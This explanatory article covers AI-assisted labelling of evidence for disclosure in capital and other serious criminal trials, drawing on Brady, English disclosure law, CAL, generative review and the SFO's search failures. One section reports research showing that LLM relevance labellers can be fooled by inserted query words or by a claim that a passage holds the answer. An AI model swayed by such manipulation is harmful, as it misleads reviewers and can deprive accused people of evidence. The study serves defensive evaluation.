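# Human review of AI-assigned labels on legal documents in capital and other high-stakes trials

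## What is labelled before a trial, and what a wrong label can cost

Before a criminal trial, investigators and lawyers sort the material they have gathered and give documents labels such as "relevant to the case", "confidential between lawyer and client" or "helpful to the accused". These labels largely determine which documents the prosecution studies, which it hands to the defence and which a jury sees. Lawyers in England and Wales call the handover to the defence disclosure, and American lawyers call it discovery.

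People used to do this sorting by reading, but the volume of digital material has made that hard. Mondaq's commentary *Disclosure's Black Box* describes prosecutors working across data sets that may hold millions of records from phones, email accounts, messaging platforms and company systems. Many prosecutors therefore use technology-assisted review (TAR), software that ranks or labels documents for legal review. Some of these programs learn from labels that a person supplies during the review, and newer ones use a large language model to check each document against written instructions.

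Lawyers first argued over technology-assisted review (TAR) in civil litigation. In *AI Suppression*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026) date the first American federal ruling that expressly endorsed TAR to a 2012 civil case, and they find almost no guidance on how prosecutors should use it. Most measurements of the software therefore come from disputes between companies, while the law on what an accused person must receive comes from criminal cases.

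### From a seized phone to the courtroom

Suppose police in England are investigating a fatal stabbing and copy the main eyewitness's phone. It holds 40,000 messages, including one she sent to a friend an hour after the attack: "I never really saw his face."

The first label is relevance. The *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* governs prosecution disclosure in England and Wales, and the UK Government's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) divides the police work under it among an investigator, an officer in charge and a disclosure officer. The disclosure officer examines the material that the police have kept, reveals it to the prosecutor and certifies having done so. Any of these officers may treat an item as relevant if it seems to bear on the offence, on someone they are investigating or on the background to the events,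 unless it could not affect the case at all. The eyewitness's message easily meets this wide definition, but a person or a program has to pick it out. If the message is labelled "not relevant", it is not listed, and neither the prosecutor nor the defence learns that it exists. The police need not even keep their copy, because the duty to retain material covers only what may be relevant.

Some messages on the phone may be privileged, meaning the law protects them from disclosure, usually because they passed in confidence between a lawyer and a client. The Code does not define legal privilege or say who decides whether it applies. Such messages are usually set aside for a lawyer independent of the prosecution team, and if that lawyer confirms the label, the investigators and the prosecutor do not read them. In civil cases, each side's own lawyers label their client's privileged documents, and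 the opponent never sees the ones they withhold. The eyewitness's message is not privileged, because she was writing to a friend.

The disclosure officer next labels an item sensitive if they believe that disclosing it would create a real risk of serious prejudice to an important public interest. The Code's examples include national security, the identity of informants and the private life of a witness, which could easily cover a message on a phone. Relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use goes on one of two schedules (lists). The defence ordinarily receives the non-sensitive schedule but not the sensitive one, according to the Home Office policy paper *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (July 2026). Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) confirms that the form for sensitive material does not go to the defence. The label therefore hides both the document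 and its existence from the accused. The prosecutor still sees the entry, and an investigator separately tells the prosecutor about the rare item whose exposure would probably lead directly to a death or would directly threaten national security.

The prosecutor also chooses which documents the prosecution will rely on in court as evidence. Other relevant documents become "unused material", which, despite its name, contains most of the documents that help the accused. For each scheduled item, the prosecutor must record whether it meets the legal test for disclosure, which is whether it is favourable to the accused. The disclosure officer should already have pointed out the likely candidates, and must give the prosecutor a copy of anything that casts doubt on the reliability of a prosecution witness, as the eyewitness's message plainly does. Once the prosecutor has disclosed the message, the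 jury hears of it only if the defence lawyer decides to confront the eyewitness with it in cross-examination.

If a message reaches the non-sensitive schedule without the favourable label, the defence sees only a line describing it, not the message itself. Where listing every item separately would be disproportionate, the UK Government's Code lets the disclosure officer list a whole block by quantity and generic title, such as "39,000 messages, witness's handset". Items that might meet the disclosure test must still have their own entries, but somebody has to recognise them first. After the accused serves a defence statement setting out what is in dispute, the disclosure officer must review the retained material again. This may catch some messages that were missed, but not any that the police did not retain.

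American practice varies more by jurisdiction. Some places have open-file discovery, under which prosecutors may hand over large bodies of material without first separating the items that favour the defence. The labels still matter there, but the defence has to search the material.

### *Brady v. Maryland*

The leading American case on a document favourable to the defence that stayed in the prosecution's files is *Brady v. Maryland* (Justice Douglas, 1963), a death-penalty case. Maryland charged John Brady and a companion, Boblit, with murder committed during a robbery and tried them separately, Brady first. Brady testified that he had taken part in the crime but that Boblit did the killing. His lawyer conceded first-degree murder and asked the jury only to add "without capital punishment" to its verdict, which would have limited the sentence to life imprisonment.

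Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one, dated 9 July 1958, in which Boblit admitted the killing. The jury convicted Brady without ruling out the death penalty, and he was sentenced to death. He learned of the statement only after an appeal court had affirmed his conviction.

Boblit's withheld statement would not have cleared Brady. Maryland's Court of Appeals noted that it implicated Brady as the one who wanted to strangle the victim, while Boblit had favoured shooting him, and the judges had "considerable doubt" about how much good it would have done Brady. They still ordered a new trial on punishment, because they could not assume that a jury would have thought it irrelevant which man did the killing. The Supreme Court upheld that order, including its limit to punishment. Justices Harlan and Black dissented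 on the limit. They were not convinced that Maryland law made the statement inadmissible on guilt, and the state's lawyer had acknowledged at the hearing that it would have been admissible for all purposes.

The statement is awkward to label because it both incriminates the accused and helps him. A reader looking for proof of Brady's guilt would have been right to select it, but might not have seen it as favourable without knowing that the defence would concede guilt and contest the sentence. The commentator in Mondaq finds the same pattern in recent English failures, some of which happened because nobody recognised the significance of material that was available all along. Brady shows that one statement out of several can be enough to put a death sentence in question. It is not evidence about machine error, because the prosecutors had no software and did not have an unmanageable number of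 documents.

### The two legal tests

Under the Brady rule, the prosecution must give the defence evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Failing to do so violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Douglas framed the duty as a response to a defence request. Hartline and colleagues recount how later decisions extended it to cases without a request and to evidence that damages the credibility of a prosecution witness. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), also a death penalty case, the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must also learn of favourable evidence known to the police. It remains unsettled whether the rule covers a document that the prosecution holds but no person has ever read.

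The rule's requirement that evidence be "material" is demanding, because courts generally take it to mean a reasonable probability that disclosure would have led to a different result.

Section 3 of the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* sets the test for England and Wales. The prosecutor must disclose any prosecution material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of assisting the case for the accused, or state in writing that there is none. A court may order that an item stay undisclosed in the public interest. This threshold is lower than the American one because the document only has to be capable of helping, and nobody has to predict a verdict. The test is also objective, in that it depends on how one might reasonably regard the document, whatever a particular prosecutor thought of it. The Home Office has agreed to have this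 stated explicitly in the *Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure* (2024), the official guidance for investigators, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

A judge who decides a Brady claim after conviction has the whole trial record, but whoever labels documents before the trial has to guess what will matter, often before the defence has revealed its case. Section 3 fits that position better, but it applies only to material that the prosecutor holds or has inspected. If the police labelled the eyewitness's message "not relevant" and never passed it on, no prosecutor applies the test to it.

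### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well labels match the documents. Recall is the share of the documents that should have a label that received it. Precision is the share of the documents given a label that should have it. In the following invented example, software searches 1,000 documents for favourable evidence, and 50 of them are favourable.

| | Favourable | Not favourable | Total |
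|---|---|---|---|
| Software selected | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Software rejected | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. Accuracy is higher, at 970 correct labels out of 1,000, or 97%, but it is much less informative, because a program that rejected every document would be 95% accurate and find no favourable evidence.

The harm a labelling error does depends on the label. For favourable evidence, low recall keeps documents from the accused, while low precision mostly wastes a reader's time. For the sensitive label, low precision hurts the defence, because it cannot see documents wrongly marked sensitive. Both kinds of error can do harm with the privilege label, since a missed label exposes confidential information and a mistaken one withholds evidence that the other side should have had.

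Recall also counts every document equally. It would be 80% whether the ten missed documents were all copies of an email the defence already has or included the equivalent of Boblit's statement. In a real case, nobody would know that the true total is 50 without reading documents that the software rejected.

### How much a person checks

A person may check every label, check a sample and use it to estimate how many errors the rest contain, or check none before the labels take effect.

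People use "every item" to mean either every document collected or every document the software selected. Under a human veto, a person reads the documents the software selected, and a document counts only if that person agrees. Under a second look, a person reads the documents the software rejected and can restore them. In the example above, a veto means reading 60 documents. It can raise precision to 100% by removing the 20 wrong ones, but it cannot raise recall above 80%, and recall will fall if the reader removes a correctly selected document. A second look can recover all ten missing documents, but it requires reading 940, nearly sixteen times as many as a veto. Reading a random tenth of those 940 would find, on average, one of the ten.

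So we learn very little from being told that there is "a human in the loop." Hartline and colleagues make this point about prosecutors whose software learns as they work. A person reviews each document the program puts forward, but the way the program is set up affects which documents those are. Under that arrangement, no one checks the documents the program passes over.

The lowest level is no longer hypothetical in England and Wales. In July 2026 the Home Office agreed to amend the Code of Practice to make clear that technology may help identify relevant and disclosable material, and that manual review of every item is not expected in every case. A commentary from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL, 2026) interprets this as the first official approval of labelling without any human review. The Home Office describes the change more modestly, with technology as an aid that does not replace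 legal duties or professional judgment. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the amendment leaves open how many items people must read, and any particular document in the rejected set may well go unread by a person.

### What makes the stakes high

A person convicted in a serious criminal trial may be imprisoned, possibly for life, and in some American jurisdictions may be executed. England and Wales have no death penalty, so English material helps explain how labelling works in capital trials but is much less useful for showing how the death penalty affects it. More kinds of documents can be favourable to the accused in a capital trial because it includes mitigation evidence, which is material about the accused or the offence offered as a reason against a death sentence.

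Labelling errors in these trials are also hard to reverse, and after an execution nothing can remedy them for the accused. Hartline and colleagues observe that if nobody has seen a document and the prosecution has the only copy, people will rarely discover that it was omitted. Even finding the omission may not be enough, because they say the burden for overturning a conviction is so high that most convictions survive a finding that the prosecution broke the Brady rule.

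The prosecution and defence also have unequal resources. The police seize the phones and hold the data, and the prosecution side chooses the software and its settings. The defence begins with a schedule and whatever the prosecutor has decided to disclose. Civil litigants are not always evenly matched either, but one side sometimes lets the other check a small set of the documents that its software rejected. In a criminal case, the prosecutor may have lawful reasons to refuse such a check, for instance because some of those documents are witness statements that the defence is not yet entitled to see. Figures from civil cases can indicate how well a program finds documents, but many come from cases where an opponent could check some of the documents it rejected.

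## How software assigns a label

Labelling is one step in a longer process, and a document can drop out before any program labels it. The table shows how a team might take the 40,000 messages from the eyewitness's phone through that process.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The phone | A copy of its contents | Chooses which devices, accounts and dates to copy |
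| Text extraction | The copy | Text, with details such as sender and time | Decides what counts as one document, and what to do with files that yield no text |
| Removal by search terms | All the text | The documents that contain the terms | Chooses the terms |
| Labelling | The remaining documents | A score or category for each | Labels examples or writes instructions |
| Cut-off | The scores | A selected set and a rejected set | Chooses the lowest score that counts |
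| Output | The selected set | Documents for a schedule, a prosecutor or an opponent | Reads all of them, some or none |

Some teams skip the search terms. In continuous active learning, labelling and cut-off happen together, because people stop reading when the program finds few additional relevant documents.

### Getting text out of a phone

A program that labels text can use only the text it receives. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that generative tools may be unable to process images, Excel files, audio and very large documents, and that some struggle with documents in several languages. It advises lawyers to plan a separate review for whatever the software cannot handle. Emory (2025), in *Case Study*, describes running 7,100 documents through aiR for Review, a generative program sold by the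 company Relativity. The program analysed 6,622 without error, leaving 478, or nearly 7%, without a usable result. Unless someone follows up on such documents, they will be missed, just like those labelled "not relevant".

Recorded speech needs a transcript and foreign-language messages usually need a translation, and mistakes in either carry through to the label. If an eyewitness says in a voice note, "I can't say it was him," and the transcript reads "I can say it was him," the program labels a statement that means the opposite of what the witness said. A person who checks the label against the transcript will find nothing wrong, and only someone who listens to the recording can catch the error.

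Somebody also has to decide what counts as one document, which is harder for phone messages than for letters. For example, a friend might text an eyewitness to a stabbing, "was it him tho?" and the eyewitness might answer, "honestly no idea." If each message is its own document, nothing in the answer connects it to the stabbing. If a year of conversation is one document, the answer is one line among thousands, and a label on the whole conversation doesn't show where it is. Grouping messages by day keeps most questions and answers together, but separates them when the answer arrives the next morning.

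### Removing documents by search terms

A Boolean search keeps the documents that contain chosen words or combinations of words, such as "knife OR stab". It is cheap and easy to explain, and it can shrink a collection before anyone pays to label it. But the labelling program would never receive the eyewitness's message, "I never really saw his face," if this search were run first, because the message contains neither word.

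Lawyers are not good at estimating how much their searches miss. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals write searches for 51 requests. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. Roughly 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may explain their confidence, since they couldn't see the ones they had missed.

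Relevant documents that the search terms miss add to those the software misses. If the search terms keep 70% of the relevant documents and the software then finds 80% of those, overall recall is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, but a team that tests only the software will report 80%.

### Continuous active learning

In early TAR programs, people labelled a set of training documents, the software built a model from them, and the team then applied the finished model to everything else. Continuous active learning (CAL) does away with the separate training stage. Cormack and Grossman, who developed the method, set out a version in 2015 that works roughly as follows:

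1. A person supplies one relevant document or a short description of what such a document would contain.
2. The program takes 100 random documents and provisionally treats them as not relevant. It then trains a classifier, a formula that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to score a document.
3. The program drops the random documents from the training set, ranks the collection and shows the person the highest-scoring document not yet read.
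4. The person labels it "relevant" or "not relevant", and the label joins the training set.
5. The program trains again with a fresh random 100 and shows the next batch, which is about a tenth larger each time. The loop continues until the person has found enough.

Treating random documents as irrelevant is safe enough when relevant documents are rare, and the program discards these provisional labels after each round. Cormack and Grossman's more recent work retrains the model after every label.

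The method works because relevant documents tend to share vocabulary, so each one a person confirms helps the software find others like it. But a relevant document with unusual vocabulary may stay near the bottom of the ranking throughout the review. For this reason, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend sampling the lower ranks from time to time, and note that well-designed programs mix some random documents into the queue. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, but here they describe a weakness in a kind of product their employer sells.

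A reviewer's mistakes also affect other documents. In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on a trial of review software, Cameron points out that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the program trains on the wrong label. It then ranks similar documents lower, so the reviewer is less likely to see them.

The CAL procedure has no rule for when to stop, as *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) notes, and researchers have proposed many. In practice, teams usually stop when relevant documents become scarce. Suppose an officer has read 10,000 of the 40,000 messages and found only two relevant ones in the last 500, a rate of 0.4%. Even if the rate among the 30,000 unread messages is a quarter of that, another 30 relevant messages remain. Finding them would be slow work, but any of them could matter to the defence.

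### The scalable variant

Under CAL, a person reads every document it selects, so the work grows with the number of relevant documents. *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) introduced a variant, S-CAL, to avoid this. The program divides the collection into batches, and people label only a small sample from each. It learns from those labels and ranks the entire collection, including the documents nobody has read. According to Grossman, a fixed amount of training remained effective in collections ranging from thousands to millions of documents.

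In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) trained S-CAL on 2,000 labelled documents from a collection of 45,004. Converting the text into numbers took less than an hour, and training and labelling then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. S-CAL also uses its sample to estimate recall and precision at each possible cut-off.

This method saves work because people accept the model's labels for most of the collection. One wrong human label among the 2,000 can therefore affect many documents that no person will read. The sample may also miss rare kinds of favourable evidence. If only five messages on the phone concern how well the eyewitness could see, the sample may include none of them, and the model will have no example to learn from.

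### Generative AI review

Generative AI review replaces labelled examples with written instructions, called a prompt. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers find they can take most of the prompt from the written guidance they would give to human reviewers. The program sends each document and the prompt to a large language model, which returns a category and a short explanation. In aiR for Review, the categories are 1 (not relevant), 2 (borderline), 3 (relevant) and 4 (very relevant). The model labels each document independently, so its labelling does not drift as a tired reviewer's might. It also does not learn during the review, so a lawyer who notices a mistake must change the prompt and run the documents again.

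Most of the human work therefore comes before the full run. In Emory's case, the 7,100 documents all concerned one broad issue, and senior lawyers wanted them sorted into nine closely related sub-issues. The lawyers picked 10 to 15 examples of each and used half to develop the instructions, comparing the program's labels with their own and revising the wording over four rounds. By the fourth round, the program made no errors on these examples for two sub-issues. For two others, the last revision slightly increased false alarms without helping the program find more relevant documents. The lawyers had held back the other half of the examples to test the instructions on new documents, and the program performed somewhat worse on them.

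The program did well on sub-issues that depended on the meaning of a document's content and less well on those that depended on date ranges or particular parties, so the team added ordinary searches. Under the standard cut-off, the program rejected 4,618 documents for all nine sub-issues. The team sampled these and found that 9% were relevant, which suggests about 415 relevant documents in the whole rejected set, though the relevant ones in the sample were of low importance.

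*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which compared aiR for Review with human labels on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. The program reached 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but its labels for specific issues were less consistent. "Favourable to the accused" is closer to an issue label than to a relevance label because it depends on what the defence disputes, so the program would probably apply it less accurately than the relevance figures suggest.

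The explanations help lawyers find faults in their instructions. However, Ahmadia and colleagues caution that an explanation may not reflect how the model produced the label, and that a fluent one can make a reviewer too trusting.

### How wording changes the labels

Small changes in the instructions can greatly change which documents a model labels as relevant. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, gave nine language models 4,222 short passages retrieved for 129 search queries. Human assessors had already graded every passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) and gave 33% a 2 or 3, which the researchers counted as relevant. GPT-4 rated 53% of the passages relevant when its instructions contained little more than the scale, 57% when it was asked how useful the passage would be for a report, and 31% when it was asked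 for an explanation with the score.

GPT-4 did not select the same passages as the people, even at 31%, the share closest to the human figure. The published precision figures imply that it found about 63% of the relevant passages under the "explanation" instructions and about 91% under the "report" instructions. A team looking for favourable evidence would prefer the "report" instructions, even though they bring in many more irrelevant passages. GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, varied less, selecting between 32% and 41%.

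The researchers also noticed that the passages the models wrongly selected often contained words from the query. For GPT-4, an average of 80% of the query's words appeared in those passages, compared with 69% in the passages it correctly rejected. To test whether these words caused the errors, the researchers used passages whose correct score was always 0. Some consisted of 100 randomly chosen English words. Others were real passages that both the human assessor and the model had judged irrelevant. The researchers then inserted the query at a random point in the passage or scattered its words throughout.

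With the shortest instructions, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the full query. Other instructions reduced these errors, and GPT-4o made few of them. The models made more errors on the real passages, although GPT-4 usually raised their score only to 1. In a separate test, the researchers began each passage with a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. This did not affect how most of the larger models scored the nonsense passages, and those models made few errors on the real ones.

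The tests used web passages and models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current software or to police data. The finding more likely to hold is that GPT-4 agreed with the human assessors about as well as people agreed with one another in earlier studies, and that the weakness did not show in that overall score. Like other false alarms, these do more harm when the label is "sensitive" than when it is "favourable".

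### The eyewitness's message under both methods

Suppose the disclosure officer starts CAL with a message that says the accused "stabbed him outside the club". The officer confirms more messages about the stabbing, and the classifier gives high weights to words such as "knife", "blood" and the accused's name. A message that says "I never really saw his face" contains none of these words. Cormack and Grossman's 2015 program would have ignored every word in it except "face", because the others are on the standard list of common English words that the program excluded. The message gets a low score, and the officer stops reviewing before reaching it.

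The message could still rise if the officer labelled a similar one, such as "couldn't see his face, too dark", as relevant. It could also reach the officer early and get the wrong label, because read on its own it might be about a bad date. Slang makes labelling harder because the classifier treats "shank" and "knife" as unrelated words until someone labels examples that contain them. The 2015 program also ignored any word that appeared only once in the collection.

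A language model has a better chance of recognising what the sentence means. But if the instructions are to select messages that "describe the stabbing or identify the attacker", the model might reasonably give a 2 to the eyewitness's message, which does neither, and explain that the writer did not see a man's face and does not mention an attack. The model could also miss a message that uses a local nickname for the accused, unless the instructions say whom the nickname refers to.

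Better instructions would ask for anything the eyewitness wrote about what she could or could not see, and would supply the time of the message and the messages around it. But to write such instructions, the officer has to realise that identification may be in dispute, perhaps before the accused has said so. A model that selects the message as relevant could still get the second label wrong, by treating the message as proof that she was at the scene and so labelling it as helpful to the prosecution.

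### Choosing the cut-off

Whether a message with a score of 2 goes any further depends on the cut-off. Here is the earlier example of 1,000 documents, 50 of them favourable, with invented scores on the four-point scale:

| Lowest score that counts | Documents selected | Favourable ones among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (very relevant) | 25 | 22 | 44% | 88% |
| 3 (relevant) | 60 | 40 | 80% | 67% |
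| 2 (borderline) | 150 | 47 | 94% | 31% |

The software does the same work in all three rows. By counting borderline documents, the lawyer gains seven favourable ones but has 90 more to read. That may not be worth the money in a commercial dispute, but it is well worth an afternoon's reading if one of the seven is the eyewitness's message.

Emory's team used 3 as the standard cut-off but accepted a 2 for two especially important sub-issues, after finding in tests that this caught many more relevant documents with a reasonable number of false alarms. Cormack and Grossman found a similar trade-off in data from a comparison by the law firm Redgrave. In that comparison, aiR for Review reached its headline recall of nearly 88% only if documents marked "marginal" or "error" counted as selected. Excluding both groups improved agreement with the expert whose labels served as the standard, but lowered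 recall.

Cormack and Grossman object that the generative program offered only these two workable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them, whereas CAL and S-CAL rank documents individually and allow a cut-off anywhere in the ranking. They developed CAL and S-CAL, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the limitation follows from the generative program's use of a few broad categories. A team that keeps the scores from either kind of program can lower the cut-off later without labelling everything again, for instance after a defence statement shows what is in dispute.

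### Why privilege is harder

The words of a document are often enough to show that it is relevant, but privilege depends much more on who was communicating, in what role and who else was included. A program given only the words "What should I tell the police?" therefore cannot determine whether the message is privileged. It probably is if the accused sent it to his solicitor, but probably not if he sent it to his cousin. Adding the cousin to the conversation with the solicitor may destroy the protection.

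*Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the use of Relativity's aiR for Privilege in a competition case. Before the program could label anything, a lawyer had to establish whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the documents was on the client's side, on the other side or neutral. This preparation took nearly two weeks for about 500,000 documents. The program then put many documents into categories between "privileged" and "not privileged", including one for messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice and one for messages full of legal language with no apparent lawyer.

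These categories needed closer human review, and the firm also sampled the clearer ones. It still estimated a saving of about 75% over having contract lawyers read everything. A seized phone could be harder than a company's email, because a contact saved as "Dave" may be a solicitor, a friend or both, and the phone may contain nothing that settles the question.

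## Errors that keep evidence from the accused

Wrongly labelling a message "not relevant" is harder to discover than failing to recognise a privileged one. If a program labels an eyewitness's message "not relevant", no investigator reads it, and the defence cannot complain because it doesn't know the message exists. Suppose instead that the program treats the accused's messages to "Dave" as ordinary chat, and Dave turns out to be his solicitor. The investigators read what the accused told his lawyer, which is a serious breach, but the solicitor will recognise his own advice if it turns up in the prosecution's papers and can complain to the judge.

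### Which errors do the most harm

Releasing a mislabelled document can do damage that no court can undo. An informant whose name reaches the accused may be killed. A prosecutor who has read the defence's plans cannot forget them, although a judge can take the prosecutor off the case. Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials* reports an oversight body's findings about the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The body found that the SFO had no reliable system for tracking confidential communications with lawyers and relied on outside lawyers to understand what was privileged. It called this a "significant risk" to the office's cases.

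Burying a useful document among useless ones harms the defence less than withholding it, because the defence still has the document. American lawyers call a huge, unsorted handover a document dump. Hartline and colleagues report that most lower federal courts that have considered dumps accept them under the Brady rule, as long as the prosecution hasn't padded the material to hide something and the defence can search it. One appeal court accepted a handover of millions of pages. A minority of courts disagree. In 2010, a federal court in California held that disclosure must at some point include identifying what matters. The harm depends on the defence's time, money and software. A company's lawyers can run their own TAR over a million documents, but a court-appointed lawyer with a murder trial in six weeks may never get through them.

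Handing over every document can still be the safer choice for the accused. The US Department of Justice's manual tells prosecutors with large volumes of third-party evidence to consider giving the defence access to all of it, in case a well-meant review misses something. The defence then has a chance of finding a document that the prosecution's software overlooked, although the search will be hard.

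For the accused, the gravest error is missed favourable evidence. It can leave an innocent person convicted, or leave someone in Brady's position under a death sentence that a better-informed jury might not have allowed. It is also the hardest error to notice, because neither side knows about the document and judges mostly rule on disputes that somebody raises. The defence might still learn of the message by chance from the eyewitness's friend, who has her own copy.

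Court records provide little information about how often prosecutors miss such documents. In a study of 386 Brady rulings from 2004 to 2022, cited by Hartline and colleagues, Jennifer Mason McAward found that 42% of the violations were unintentional. Her study could not count the documents that nobody found.

### Scattered mistakes and systematic faults

Two programs can miss the same number of favourable documents and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the eyewitness sent five messages doubting that she could identify the attacker, and each program finds 80% of the favourable documents on the phone. If one program's misses are scattered at random, the chance that it misses all five messages is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so the defence will almost certainly get at least one. But if the other program misses documents for a shared reason, such as the absence of any word about the stabbing,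 it may well miss all five.

This protection depends on the evidence being repeated. If the eyewitness expressed her doubt only once, a random miss harms the defence as much as a systematic one.

A systematic fault, such as a bad setting, also affects every trial in which the office uses the software, while a tired reviewer who skips a message affects only one. Running the same search again won't help, because it will return the same incomplete results. A systematic fault may also remove mostly incriminating or mostly favourable documents, whereas random misses remove both kinds alike.

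The advantage of a systematic fault over thousands of unrelated slips is that once somebody identifies it, the office can work out which cases it affected and repeat the search properly. But at the SFO, identifying the fault took more than a decade.

### The Serious Fraud Office and the full stop

For years the SFO kept case documents on a platform called Autonomy Introspect, and its staff searched them by keyword. Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence solicitor, writes in the *Law Gazette* that because of the way the office set up the platform in 2009, a search for a word missed it if certain punctuation marks came directly after it. In his example, a search for "bribe" would miss the sentence "I have paid a bribe." The searcher had to type "bribe." with the full stop. A search for "face" would have missed the eyewitness's message, "I never really saw his face.", for the same reason.

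The fault probably affected short documents most. A forty-page contract that uses "commission" thirty times will almost certainly use it somewhere without punctuation after it, so a search still returns the contract. A one-line email may use the word only once, just before the full stop, and the search would then miss the email.

The problem emerged during the fraud prosecution of Richard Morris, former chief executive of the security company G4S in the UK and Ireland. Houssemayne du Boulay, who represented him, says the SFO wrote in the summer of 2022 that it had missed a key document supporting his defence "because of the punctuation". The letter did not explain what that meant. In March 2023 the SFO offered no evidence against Morris and two other defendants, which ended the case in their favour. BCL Solicitors' *Punctuation Issues Leave Question Mark Over Historic SFO Convictions* (2025)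 attributes the collapse to repeated delays over disclosure, so the punctuation fault may not have been the only cause.

BCL Solicitors quote an April 2024 report by HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate, which inspects the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), as finding that the SFO's internal guidance explained how punctuation affected searches. But in a letter to defendants, quoted in a freedom-of-information request, the SFO acknowledged that the teams in two unrelated cases did not know they had to allow for it. Houssemayne du Boulay recalls that nobody told the defence lawyers either, although the SFO had invited them to propose search terms. Asking the defence for search terms is meant to catch what the prosecution overlooks, but both sides could choose sensible words and still miss documents because neither the case team nor the defence knew how the search worked.

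The inspectorate had also missed the problem. In October 2019 it reported no issues with Autonomy or its replacement, Axcelerate, which the SFO had used for every new case since May 2018.

### The review of 66 past convictions

The Serious Fraud Office then had to find out whether the fault had affected people already convicted in its cases. In *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, published in February 2025, the office acknowledged that the search rules could have caused it to miss material it should have disclosed, although it had seen no evidence that this had happened. Staff first looked at how each case team had written its search terms, giving priority to defendants in prison. They ruled out many cases at that stage and marked others for further enquiry, which could include running searches again.

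A year later the Serious Fraud Office (2026) reported that it had identified 66 past cases with convictions and had three left to review. It had found nothing that cast doubt on the safety of any conviction.

That is some reassurance, but less than 63 complete repeat searches would have given. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) said that by the date of the request it had re-run search terms in four cases and found nothing of concern. The number may have risen since, and a team that had searched for both "bribe" and "bribe." may not have needed to repeat its search. Still, even after the 2026 announcement, Houssemayne du Boulay thought it unclear in how many cases the SFO had re-run the terms to check for missed documents.

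The review also applied a narrower test than the one for disclosure before trial. A prosecutor must disclose a document that might help the defence, whereas the review looked for documents that might make a conviction unsafe. In March 2026 the SFO announced that it had found undisclosed material. *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the office accepted it should have disclosed the material to a defendant before trial but maintained that it did not undermine the conviction. The defence may disagree, and *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software* (Coyle, 2026) mentions reports that a convicted person could use evidence disclosed in the review in an appeal.

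### London Mining and the unopened files

In late November 2025 the SFO discovered a different fault in Autonomy. The software had failed to process some container files, such as zipped folders and exported Outlook mailboxes, and nobody had gone back to them. Software has to open a container file before anyone can search the files inside it.

The discovery came as the SFO was preparing for the trial of three people connected with London Mining, a company with an iron ore mine in Sierra Leone. In 2023 the SFO had charged the former chief executive Graeme Hossie, the former finance chief Rachel Rhodes and the consultant Ariel Armon with conspiring to make corrupt payments to a public official there. Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026) reports that almost 600,000 items were missed, of which 19,000 needed review for disclosure.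 Reviewing 19,000 items at one minute each would take one person about eight working weeks.

Houssemayne du Boulay, who also represented Armon, writes that the SFO conceded it could not be ready for trial. The SFO had earlier agreed, reluctantly, to re-run its search terms but had refused to say how many documents the first searches had missed. On 12 February 2026 it offered no evidence against any of the three defendants because its director had concluded there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction. None of the published accounts shows that the missing files contained anything that cleared the defendants. Losing documents can therefore prevent a trial as well as deprive an accused person of a defence.

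The container fault may have affected about 20 other cases. When the Serious Fraud Office announced this, it had resolved one of them and found no sign of missed material in it. The earlier review of the 66 convictions had not exposed the fault. Checking how teams wrote their search terms can reveal a missing full stop, but not a mailbox that failed to open.

Autonomy's punctuation rule affected a keyword search and the unopened containers were a processing failure, so neither fault was an AI labelling error. A language model that reads every document would not miss "bribe." because of a full stop, but either fault could keep a document from reaching the model.

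The SFO has stressed that the container fault does not affect its current system, but that system has had an "encoding issue" that changed how some words appeared in documents and took months to fix. Houssemayne du Boulay argues that replacing the software does not address the real problem, because the harm arose when the SFO failed to tell people about the punctuation rule and nobody reprocessed the containers. He has represented defendants against the SFO and is not neutral, but the office's own letter about case teams that did not know the punctuation rule supports him. He wants the SFO to obtain the external accreditation for handling digital evidence that dozens of police forces and other law enforcement bodies already hold.

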